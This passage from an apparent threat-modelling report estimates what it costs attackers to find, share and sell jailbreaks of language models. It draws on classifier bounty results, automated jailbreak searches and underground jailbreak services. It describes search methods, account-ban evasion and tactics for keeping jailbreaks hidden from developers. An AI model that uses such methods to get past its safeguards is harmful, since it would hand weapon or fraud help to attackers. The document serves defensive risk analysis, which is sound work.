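Often the scammer may not need one, because the messages are friendly and each looks harmless on its own. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated conversations through three moderation tools that developers use to catch harmful content. The tools flagged up to 18.8% of the conversations, but every flag the researchers checked was a reaction to something innocent. With F close to zero, the main cost is the conversation itself, in model fees (c) or human labour (t).

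The choice between the two depends on the price of labour. In the earlier example of a ten-hour conversation, a worker on $1 an hour cost less than $14 of model use, and a worker on $7.25 an hour cost much more. In one scam-compound division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of the staff worked on the conversations. In interviews from late 2024 and 2025, all 34 insiders they asked about AI said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, for example to translate messages or draft replies. But they said trafficked labour was still cheaper than automating the conversations through a paid connection to a model. This may change as models get cheaper, or as police raids make compounds more expensive to run.

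Malware can fall on either side. If a model helps write one program that infects a million machines, the jailbreak again costs less than half a cent per victim. Getting the program onto the machines costs more. Herley's 2014 paper cites a market in which criminals paid $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines, or 10 to 18 cents each. At those prices, t is at least 25 times each victim's share of the jailbreak cost.

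That changes if the malware queries a model during each attack. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype that does this to adapt its code and ransom note to the victim. One complete run cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's GPT-5 prices. Here m is one, and the model fee is several times the old price of an infected machine. If the model's safeguards also blocked these requests and each jailbreak lasted for only ten runs, the discovery cost would be $400 per victim, more than either of those amounts. An attacker could avoid this cost by using an open-weight model, and *Ransomware 3.0* suggests that smaller open-weight models could be capable enough.

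Guidance through a long technical project, such as building a weapon, differs from the other three because the attacker plans one attack instead of many. The cost of the whole attack is therefore more useful than the cost per victim, even if the attack would harm many people.

Suppose the project requires 300 answers. The fees would total $30, which hardly matters. If each jailbreak stops working after ten uses, the attacker needs thirty of them, which cost $120,000 in total. The novice whom Clymer and colleagues consider has less than $30,000 and couldn't afford this. If a universal jailbreak lasts for the whole project, the attacker pays $4,000 only once.

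Clymer and colleagues measure this burden in time instead of money. At three requests a day, the project would take 100 days. One lasting jailbreak adds forty hours, or five working days. Thirty short-lived ones add 150 working days, more than the project itself.

Finding jailbreaks therefore accounts for most of the cost if they are narrow or short-lived. If they last, most of the cost is in equipment, materials and practical work. For hacking, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, propose judging a model by how much it lowers the cost of each stage of an attack, with most attention to the stages that cause attackers the most trouble. If one stage costs $100 and another $10,000, a model that makes the first stage free saves the attacker about 1%. A model that halves the cost of the second stage saves about 50% and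 is much more dangerous.

### Attackers who never do the calculation

Predicting criminals' behaviour from a formula may seem naive, because few of them will ever estimate L or m. Many are badly informed about what their schemes cost, and some are just hopeful.

Economists have long faced the same objection about companies. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes Armen Alchian's 1950 answer that, whatever people were thinking when they chose, those who make profits survive and "those who suffer losses disappear". Suppose a thousand people each pick a criminal scheme at random, and one scheme in ten makes money. If everyone who loses money gives up within a year, the hundred who remain will all be running profitable schemes. They will look as though they had calculated, and newcomers may copy them.

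This pressure may be stronger on criminals than on ordinary companies. A post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a security blog, notes that a malware gang can't raise money from investors and has to pay for new products out of its profits. So it can't lose money for years while it looks for a scheme that works. Hughes and colleagues call the conditions for criminal innovation "far harsher" than those for legitimate technology companies, and say that many experiments fail before they grow. On the forums they studied, people in 2026 often announced that they had finished software with AI help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

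Some attackers also weigh costs deliberately. Gressel and colleagues found that romance-baiting operators ask about a person's job, family and investments in the first few conversations, and drop people who seem poor or sceptical. They do this because building trust takes so much labour.

Competition also reduces what attackers gain. *A Profitless Endeavor* argues that people keep taking up phishing until the average phisher earns no more than they could elsewhere. Since phishers then have little to gain by staying, even a small increase in cost could drive some of them out. A cheap jailbreak, by contrast, could attract newcomers.

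Selection doesn't eliminate all unprofitable attacks. Schneier's *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* compares spam and password theft to fishing, where new boats keep arriving even when catches are poor. If new criminals constantly replace those who give up, many attacks at any moment will come from people who are losing money, and their victims suffer just as much. Selection also takes time, so it may lag behind when the price of AI models or jailbreaks changes quickly. It doesn't apply to someone who plans a single attack out of hatred and doesn't expect to profit. For crimes committed for money, the formula is better at predicting which schemes will last than who will try one next month.

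### From cost to expected harm

A profitable attack may still do little harm, so a threat model also has to estimate how often the attack will happen and how much damage it will do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* does this for ransomware by multiplying four numbers. Ten gangs, each making 200 attacks a year with a 6.4% chance of success and $800,000 of damage per success, would cause about $102 million of damage a year.

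*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* then uses the attackers' income to check these assumptions. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms, or $210,000 per member, and each member might keep $150,000 after costs. That is well above the $30,000 a year the paper assumes a cybersecurity professional earns in Russia, so the estimate is plausible. If the members had lost money, the assumed number of attacks would probably have been too high. A defender could make the same check on any forecast of AI misuse by subtracting the cost per victim from the expected gain.

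Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, propose a measure that combines cost and severity for a single answer from a model:

Expected Harm = Severity × Pr(Execution | Model Response)

The second factor is the probability that a person who has the answer can carry out the harm. It falls as the execution cost (the expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles involved) rises. Chen and colleagues score both severity and execution cost from 1 to 5.

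Their execution cost is closest to t, since it covers what the attacker has to do after the model has answered. It leaves out the cost of getting the answer and the number of people the attacker can reach with it. A five-point scale is also too coarse for differences such as $400 versus $0.004 per victim, a factor of 100,000. The cost formula, however, has no term for severity, so it would give the same result for two attacks that each cost $4,000, even if one emptied a bank account and the other released a chemical weapon.

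## Measuring what it costs to break a model's safeguards

Most of the examples so far have used an invented figure of $4,000 for F, the cost of finding one working jailbreak. Several groups have measured the real cost in hours of expert work, queries (requests sent to the model) or dollars. These units are hard to convert into one another, and each leaves out something an attacker would have to pay for.

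### Hours, queries and dollars

A contest that Anthropic held in February 2025 shows how much the choice of unit matters. The company invited the public to attack a version of Claude protected by Constitutional Classifiers. These safety classifiers are trained on examples that a model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations and found one universal jailbreak. The company paid $55,000 in prizes.

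One universal jailbreak therefore took 3,700 hours, 300,000 conversations and $55,000 in prize money. At the $100 an hour from the opening example, the hours would be worth $370,000, almost seven times the prize money.

A lone attacker would not have to spend any of these totals, which include the work of people who gave up and people who tried ideas that had already failed for others. The winning team had two members and the contest lasted a week, so they could have spent at most 336 hours between them, even without sleep.

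The hours experts need to break a model also depend on what they already know. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) once broke a model in about ten minutes using a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes don't include the time someone else spent finding that attack. Davies, who reports the ten minutes, calls expert time a "pretty rough metric".

A count of queries is more objective, and it shows how much suspicious traffic the developer could notice. But it counts a message that took an expert an hour to write the same as one that a program generated in a second.

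Dollars are the most convenient unit for a threat model because they fit into the cost formula directly. However, most published dollar figures cover only the fees for using the model, and leave out wages, the cost of building the attack software, and the loss of any accounts that the model's developer closes.

### What people can do by hand

Before the public contest, Anthropic asked outside red-teamers to attack a prototype of the classifiers. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get all ten forbidden questions answered. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical.

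In the public contest, the classifiers held for five days. Over the last two days, four entrants got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic counted only one of their jailbreaks as universal. Another was nearly universal, but the entrant who found it had to adapt it to some of the questions and supply parts of one answer.

The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Entrants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker could learn this only by trying to follow the answer's instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally fix weaknesses as it found them.

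*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further attacks on the original design and three successors. It counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that get answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The query count for the final system comes from a summary by Anthropic.

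| Design | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | Four, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | One, after 100 hours |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | None in the bounty programme |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | None |

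A single attacker would probably spend much closer to these 27 hours than to the thousands of hours in the earlier tests. At $100 an hour, 27 hours would cost $2,700, and the universal jailbreak that took 100 hours would have cost $10,000. The invented figure of $4,000 is therefore the right order of magnitude for a jailbreak made by hand.

Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. It adds about 1% to the developer's computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. But its low rate of high-risk vulnerabilities is based on a single one found in 198,000 queries. At the original design's rate, that many queries would produce between three and four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final system is probably better, but these counts alone can't prove it.

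Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but more expert red-teamers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty programme in which everyone fails is therefore weak evidence about what a more skilled attacker could do.

AISI's tests also show that some safeguards have become much stronger. The model that took ten minutes to break came out six months before the one that took more than seven hours, so the time rose about fortyfold. When Davies spoke in December 2025, the latest models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours, and AISI had broken every model it had tested. AISI's methods had become more sophisticated as defences improved, so these times probably understate the progress.

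Davies attributes the progress mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, because more capable models are only slightly harder to break. In a contest that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, capability explained about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. People who build threat models therefore shouldn't assume that the next model will be harder to break just because it is more capable.

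### A test of automated search

If software can search for jailbreaks, attackers no longer have to pay an expert to find each one. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at the nonprofit FAR.AI tested how far software can do this. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

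The researchers had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Trying every candidate jailbreak on every request would have been too expensive, so they worked in three stages. They first tried each candidate on eight requests per field and kept it for a field if it worked on at least four. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and again kept those that worked on at least half. Finally, they tried the remaining candidates on all 72 requests and counted those that worked on at least 75% as universal jailbreaks.

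| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert candidates | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200, if one exists |

The true jailbreak counts may be higher. The researchers used automated graders to decide whether each answer was relevant, compliant and detailed enough to be harmful. Compared with human judgements of 600 answers, the graders missed 23.6% of the successes and wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures. If the missed successes were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%, which is below the threshold.

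A newer model isn't always harder to break. In four of the five fields, the expert's candidates included at least as many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 as for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the fifth, biology, the number fell from ten to none.

### How the researchers price a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues calculated the averages of $58 and $278 by dividing what they spent on testing each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. They found 63 for Grok 4.5 at $58 each, so they spent about $3,650 on testing it.

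But an attacker may need only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 could be small variations on the same idea. The researchers therefore also estimate what a careful attacker would spend before finding the first one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

The price per attempt is the fee for one request and its answer. The number of candidates depends on how common working jailbreaks are. The researchers raise this number when the working jailbreaks closely resemble one another, because ten versions of the same idea expose only one weakness.

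The number of attempts per candidate depends on how sure the attacker wants to be. A single success could be luck, and the researchers calculate that it takes 103 attempts to confirm that a candidate clears the 75% bar. A careful attacker first tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and makes the other 95 attempts only with the candidates that remain.

Suppose an attempt costs ten cents, one candidate in fifty is universal, and one in ten passes the quick check. An attacker who tests every candidate fully makes 103 attempts on each of fifty candidates, which costs $515. The quick check lowers the average to 17.5 attempts per candidate and the total cost to $87.50. The researchers estimate that the quick check makes the search about five to eleven times cheaper.

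By this method, the first universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 in Grok 4.5, depending on the field, and $307 to $581 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak in either model. The estimates also depend on how the attacker runs the quick check. Under the alternatives the researchers tried, the typical cost ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini, but Gemini always cost more than Grok.

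FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), uses the simple averages, which make the attacks look cheaper. It lists $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber field, but an attacker who wants only one jailbreak would pay an estimated $206. It also says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every field. This doesn't match the technical report, which counts a jailbreak as universal if it meets the threshold in just one field and found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. A threat model for biological attacks should not use the $58 figure.

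### What "above $14,200" means

Timm and colleagues couldn't calculate an average for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol because they had no successes to divide by, so they used a statistical rule instead. If nothing works in n independent tries, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, for example, the rate is probably below three in 1,000, so an attacker would need to try more than 333 candidates on average. The researchers estimated that a search of the length this rule implies would cost $14,200.

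This figure is a lower bound on the average cost, and it assumes that a universal jailbreak exists among the kinds of candidate they tested. If none exists, an attacker could spend any amount on this search and find nothing. A lucky attacker could also spend much less than the average by finding one on the first try. The bound doesn't apply to other search methods, which might be cheaper.

The floor depends on how much the researchers tested as well as on how strong the safeguards are. If they had tried ten times as many candidates without success, the floor would have been about ten times as high, even though the models would have been no safer. They also give the same floor for every model and field in which they found nothing. Grok 4.5 in biology therefore has the same floor as Claude Fable 5, so the floor can't show which is harder to break.

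The same rule applies to the test of Anthropic's final classifiers. If red-teamers find no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours, we can be 95% confident that similar people would need at least 570 hours on average to find one, assuming one exists and they are equally likely to find it in any hour.

### What an expert adds

Comparing the two sets of candidates gives an estimate of how much an expert's skill raises the success rate. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, a ratio of about 12. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%, a ratio of about 26.

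This advantage is small in dollar terms. If random search finds a jailbreak for $58, hiring an expert can save at most $58. An expert charging $100 an hour would have to finish within 35 minutes to be worth the fee, or in just under three hours for Gemini. Expert-made jailbreaks were more likely to work in three or more fields, but someone planning a single attack might have little use for that.

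The expert and the random search also tended to do best on the same combinations of model and field. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations by success rate, once for each approach, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. They conclude that the expert attacked the same weak points more effectively rather than finding different ones. If so, an attacker can make up for a lack of expertise by letting software try more candidates.

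However, the test's design made this result more likely. Both sets used the same building blocks, and the expert had to spread the 500 candidates evenly across 23 basic strategies and did not tailor them to any model. An expert free to invent a new method, as AISI did for the model that took it more than seven hours to break, might have found other weaknesses.

The comparison also can't measure the value of skill against the best-defended models, because neither approach broke them. Skill may matter far more there. The more expert red-teamers succeeded against Anthropic's two-stage classifiers after everyone in the bounty programme had failed.

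### Whether jailbreaks resist automation

These tests show that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't require skilled manual work. Random combinations of mostly public material were enough, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that a person could find some of that material in about fifteen minutes with a search engine. Threat models therefore can't rely on the need for skilled work to keep misuse of these two models rare.

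Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same search, but it didn't include automated methods that adapt to a model's responses. Timm and colleagues left these out because running them on so many candidates and requests would have cost too much. They note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

A short news item, AInauten's *ACE a dynamic benchmark measuring the cost to break AI agents*, describes a benchmark that records how much an autonomous AI attacker spends trying to breach six low-cost models. The attacker spent an average of $10.21 on Claude Haiku 4.5, $1.15 on the next most resistant model and less than a dollar on each of the other four. Because the benchmark covered only low-cost models, the results reveal little about the strongest safeguards.

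The best evidence on the cost of automated attacks against safeguards comes from AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026. It reports that an automated search broke Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for about $330, using 660,000 queries. Human attackers had earlier spent 3,700 hours on the classifiers with only one full success. Long resistance to human attackers therefore doesn't show that a safeguard will resist automated attacks.

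Automating the attack took a lot of skill. AISI spent months developing the automation, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. AISI points out that Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop less skilled attackers, who would struggle to automate the attack. Anthropic has since developed countermeasures, so breaking its classifiers this way may no longer cost $330.

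The premise is still partly true, because someone has to do skilled work before the search can run. But that work builds a tool that can then produce many jailbreaks with little further effort. A threat model that relies on jailbreaks being slow to make by hand must therefore assume that the attacker has no such tool and can't get one.

### Whether jailbroken answers are worse

A working jailbreak may still make the model's answers worse. Researchers call this loss of quality the "jailbreak tax". It doesn't change the cost of finding a jailbreak, but it reduces what the attacker gains from using one.

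Cunningham and colleagues measured how much accuracy Claude Opus 4 lost under two jailbreaks, using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly. It answered 49% correctly with one jailbreak and 32.3% with the other, which is not much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

A loss of accuracy this large could ruin a long technical project. Suppose a plan requires ten correct answers in a row and errors are independent. At 74.2% accuracy, the chance of success is about 5%, while at 49% it is less than 0.1%. The loss would matter much less to a fraudster, who can read a draft message and see whether it is good enough.

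Cunningham and colleagues do not treat the loss as protection. It differed a lot between the two jailbreaks, which suggests to them that attackers could find others that cause a smaller loss. Timm and colleagues are more pessimistic, citing a 2026 paper by Daniel Zhu and others that found the jailbreak tax disappears as models become more capable. Timm and colleagues' own test can't confirm this, because it checked whether answers were detailed and relevant but not whether they were accurate.

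The large losses come from two jailbreaks on an older model, so they may not apply to current models. Unless someone has measured the damage for a given jailbreak and model, a threat model should assume that the jailbreak does not make the model's answers worse.

### Mistakes to avoid when using these figures

Timm and colleagues warn that their cost figures are for an attacker who already has their software, and the $330 figure also leaves out the months AISI spent developing its tool. Suppose a skilled attacker could reproduce AISI's tool in four weeks. At $100 an hour, those 160 hours would cost $16,000, bringing the cost of a single jailbreak to $16,330. A group that used the tool to find a hundred jailbreaks would pay $490 for each. The published figures are therefore closer to what an organised group would pay than to what a lone attacker would.

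It is also a mistake to treat one successful prompt as a reusable jailbreak. When Anthropic tested its classifiers on 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers. The roughly 440 prompts that still worked weren't necessarily universal jailbreaks.

The same caution applies to more recent results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers a contest in November 2026 in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. In separate tests, Gray Swan estimated that a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards for chemical weapons and a 2.9% chance for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, the chances were 5.7% and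 6.2%.

These rates are useful for comparing models, but they don't show whether a prompt that worked on one question would work on another. Someone who has 300 questions about a chemical weapon and a reliable universal jailbreak needs little more than 300 requests. Without a reusable jailbreak, and with a 1.4% chance of success per request, the same person would need about 21,000. At ten cents each, those requests would cost only about $2,100, but nearly all would fail, and the developer could notice the pattern. A fraudster who wants one message to send to a million people needs only one success, so the single-attempt rate is more relevant for that attacker.

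The published costs also tend to leave out the cost of replacing blocked accounts. AISI ran its search on accounts exempt from bans, and notes that a developer would probably close an ordinary account after repeated classifier warnings. If the developer closed each account after 1,000 queries, a search of 660,000 queries would use up 660 accounts.

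## Estimating how long a jailbreak lasts and how far it spreads

The costs measured so far are for finding one working jailbreak, but the person who finds it doesn't have to be the person who uses it. If an expert spends $4,000 worth of time on a jailbreak and a thousand people copy it, the cost is $4 per user, and none of them needs any skill. The number of people who can break a model's safeguards is therefore a poor guide to the number who will misuse it. A threat model also needs estimates of how jailbreaks spread and how soon they stop working.

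### Publication and private sharing

The most detailed study of jailbreaks in circulation, *Do Anything Now* (2023), uses data from the first year of ChatGPT, so its findings are best treated as historical. Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts, mostly from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. The prompts came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared jailbreaks only once. Just 28 accounts kept refining and sharing them for more than 100 days. The audience was much larger. One Reddit forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks gained 12,800 members in six months, though many may only have been curious.

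Most jailbreaks did not spread widely. The researchers sorted the prompts into 131 families of similar wording. About 91% of the families were small, and an average of two accounts shared each one over 42 days. For the 11 largest families, the average was 24 accounts over 208 days.

These figures measure how long people shared a jailbreak, which may differ from how long it worked. One highly effective prompt stayed online for more than 240 days, but the researchers tested it on versions of the models frozen in March 2023. It may have stopped working on the live version of ChatGPT long before people stopped posting it.

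Members of Discord groups also kept one family of prompts private, asking each other not to post it in public, where developers might notice it. That family took 109 days to reach the prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. A developer who watched only public sites would have learned of it more than three months late.

People can also publish jailbreaks very quickly. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), by the security company ZeroFox, describes a Russian-speaking forum user who claimed to have bypassed Claude Fable 5's restrictions on security topics within a day of its release. The user posted the complete jailbreak file and an explanation for free. ZeroFox did not establish whether the jailbreak worked.

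Sharing matters for grave attacks as well as for fraud. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attack plans. The earlier example of a would-be attacker who lacks jailbreaking skill and dares not hire an expert assumes that the attacker works alone, but a member of an organised group may only need a colleague who knows how.

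### Jailbreaks sold as a service

A jailbreak service runs a chatbot that passes each request to a commercial model with the jailbreak already applied, so the customer doesn't have to handle the prompt. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, call this the dominant kind of criminal chatbot at the end of 2025. They found no criminal group running a model it had built itself. A service called Xanthorox charged $300 a month for what it said was its own uncensored model, but the evidence suggested it secretly used models from companies such as Google.

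In *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* (Greig, 2025), an executive at the security company Darktrace says such services let people use jailbreaks they couldn't have developed themselves. The services are also easy to find. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) describes one that sold jailbroken access to Grok in August 2026. It had five public price tiers and appeared in Google's search results.

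The known revenues are modest. According to *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed*, which summarises an early academic study of these services, one of them took in more than $28,000 in two months. That would pay for seven jailbreaks at $4,000 each.

Many customers of "hacker AI" services get very little for their money. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports on services that cost between $60 and $700. Researchers examined the leaked source code of one and found more than 4,000 registered users, of whom about 200 had paid. The service ran an ordinary open-weight model that summarised public articles about cybersecurity, and some of the advertised hacking features did not exist. The security company Rapid7 (2026) also describes many of these services as short-lived or deceptive, though it considers the demand real. A threat model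 therefore shouldn't assume that every subscriber has a working jailbreak.

#### How sellers cope with short lifetimes

If jailbreaks fail quickly, a seller can charge for replacing them. Criminals already buy "crypters", tools that hide malware from antivirus programs, on these terms. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,949 posts about crypters on a Russian-language forum. Sellers offered them as maintained services, sometimes with daily updates to the part that evades detection.

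Suppose a jailbreak costs $4,000 and the seller has to replace it every week. The seller would spend about $17,300 a month, or $87 for each of 200 customers, which is well below what Xanthorox charged. A lone attacker would have to pay the full $17,300. Short lifetimes therefore deter individuals much more than they deter a business with many customers.

Such a business can start quickly. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes a forum user called Trim, who posted a free jailbreaking guide on March 13, 2026. On June 21, 100 days later, Trim announced a product that used the same methods to scan websites for weaknesses, and offered free access to the first fifty testers.

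Some sellers also make account bans less costly to users. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, describes a market for stolen access to AI models at discounts of up to 97%. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement login if the developer closes the first account. The cost of replacing banned accounts is part of c, the cost of each use, so these guarantees keep c low even for someone who is often banned.

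How much people will pay for a jailbreak also depends on the alternatives. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, reports on a subscription to an uncensored model called Luciferus, which is aimed at customers who would rather not use jailbreaks. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 32 listings related to uncensored open-weight models on three underground forums, along with instructions for building such services. Ciancaglini and Sancho judged the uncensored models that anyone can download to be weaker than the commercial model behind Xanthorox. As that gap narrows, jailbreaks become less valuable, and how long they last matters less.

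### When a jailbreak works on several models

Jailbreaks written for one model sometimes work on others. Shen and colleagues tried prompts written for ChatGPT on other developers' models, and the best prompt for each succeeded at least 91% of the time. One of those models, Dolly, hardly refused anything even without a jailbreak, so its result is weak evidence that jailbreaks transfer. Stronger evidence comes from five prompts that succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although GPT-4 was newer and more capable.

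Those models relied far more on refusal training than the best-defended models do now. Since developers now add their own classifiers, a jailbreak may get past one company's defences and fail against another's. In June 2026, ZeroFox found a Telegram seller who claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, but no Telegram offers for Fable 5. The seller may have had a different jailbreak for each model rather than one that worked on all of them.

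A jailbreak that transfers between developers' models lasts longer because one developer's fix doesn't end it. If it works on models from three developers and only one of them blocks it, the attacker can switch to either of the other two models.

### The market for solving CAPTCHAs

The closest precedent for a market in defeated safeguards is the trade in solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles of distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. Software could not reliably solve the better ones, so spammers paid people to solve them. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues studied this market in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010) by buying solutions from eight services and signing up as workers for two.

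The services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand puzzles. Workers' pay fell from as much as $10 per thousand in 2007 to as little as 50 cents in 2010, as the services recruited in lower-wage countries. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that the industry could solve about a million puzzles a day.

CAPTCHAs no longer kept spammers out, but they still made spamming more expensive. At $1 per thousand solved, each CAPTCHA added a tenth of a cent to the cost of opening an email account. Motoyama and colleagues used an estimate that each spam email earned about a thousandth of a cent, so a spammer had to send about 100 emails to recover that cost. If the email provider closed the account before then, the spammer lost money.

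Unlike a CAPTCHA solution, a jailbreak can be reused, so its cost per use keeps falling until it stops working. Every CAPTCHA is a new puzzle that takes new work, so at $1 per thousand, the second million solutions cost $1,000, the same as the first million.

A program that solves CAPTCHAs automatically is more like a jailbreak, because someone has to build it only once. Motoyama and colleagues considered a program that cost $10,000 to write and solved 30% of puzzles. It would have to attempt more than 65 million puzzles before it became cheaper than paying workers 50 cents per thousand. Websites usually changed their puzzles before a program reached that point. In December 2009, news appeared of a program that could read one popular CAPTCHA, and the provider changed the design within six weeks. The owner of one solving service called such programs "a big waste of time" after trying them.

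Quick fixes may do less to make jailbreaks unprofitable, because website owners had an advantage that AI developers lack. They could easily invent a new puzzle, and the attacker then had the harder job of writing software that could read it. With jailbreaks, as with spam and viruses, the attacker invents something new and the defender has to recognise it. Developers also can't block everything unfamiliar, because they would turn away too many ordinary users.

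### What ends a jailbreak

A jailbreak stops working when the developer retrains the model to refuse it, updates a classifier to catch it, or replaces the model with one that resists it. Closing an attacker's account ends that person's access but leaves the jailbreak usable from another account.

Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its refusal training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks, but a separate detector can be updated much more often, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025). They tested a detector on 3,900 jailbreak prompts from 2023. When trained only on the first month's data, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining cut the share missed over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, while the detector wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand. The retraining needed no human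 help because the detector learned from its own earlier judgements.

The result suggests that most new jailbreaks in 2023 resembled old ones closely enough for a regularly updated detector to catch them. This may not hold for attackers who test their prompts against the detector, since Piet and colleagues assume that nobody does. A low average miss rate can also hide a long-lived jailbreak, because the missed 0.3% could all involve one prompt that gets past the detector every time.

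A fix may also miss close variants of a jailbreak. On the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023, 71% of the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues had collected worked less than 10% of the time. The most effective prompt still worked 48% of the time, and small edits raised its success rate to as much as 86%.

The cost formula measures a jailbreak's lifetime in uses (L), but patches and new models arrive after a certain time. Converting time into uses requires the half-life, h, the time after which a jailbreak has a 50% chance of still working. If jailbreaks fail at a steady rate, the average lifetime is h divided by ln 2 (about 0.69), so a half-life of three months means an average of 4.3 months. At 1,000 uses a day, L would be about 130,000. At the earlier weapon project's three requests a day, L would be about 390, still enough for all 300 answers.

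The fraudster in this example may do worse than the calculation suggests, because 1,000 requests a day give the developer many more chances to notice the jailbreak. Sharing a jailbreak widely lowers the discovery cost per person, but it also gives the developer more chances to notice, so the jailbreak may stop working sooner. The person planning a single attack gains the most from keeping a jailbreak secret and using it rarely.

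### How disclosure works and how long it takes

Developers can't patch a jailbreak they don't know about, so its lifetime depends partly on whether the people who find it report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the reporting system is badly broken. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and both authors have reported jailbreaks.

Researchers found that, as of August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies ran bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and participants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed, and neither company's agreement clearly allowed participants to warn another developer whose model had the same weakness. Such agreements could help jailbreaks that work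 on several models last longer.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it could produce instructions for a chemical weapon. Ten months later, Barton-Cooper had received only an automated reply. The company may have acted without telling Barton-Cooper, but people building a threat model can't assume it did.

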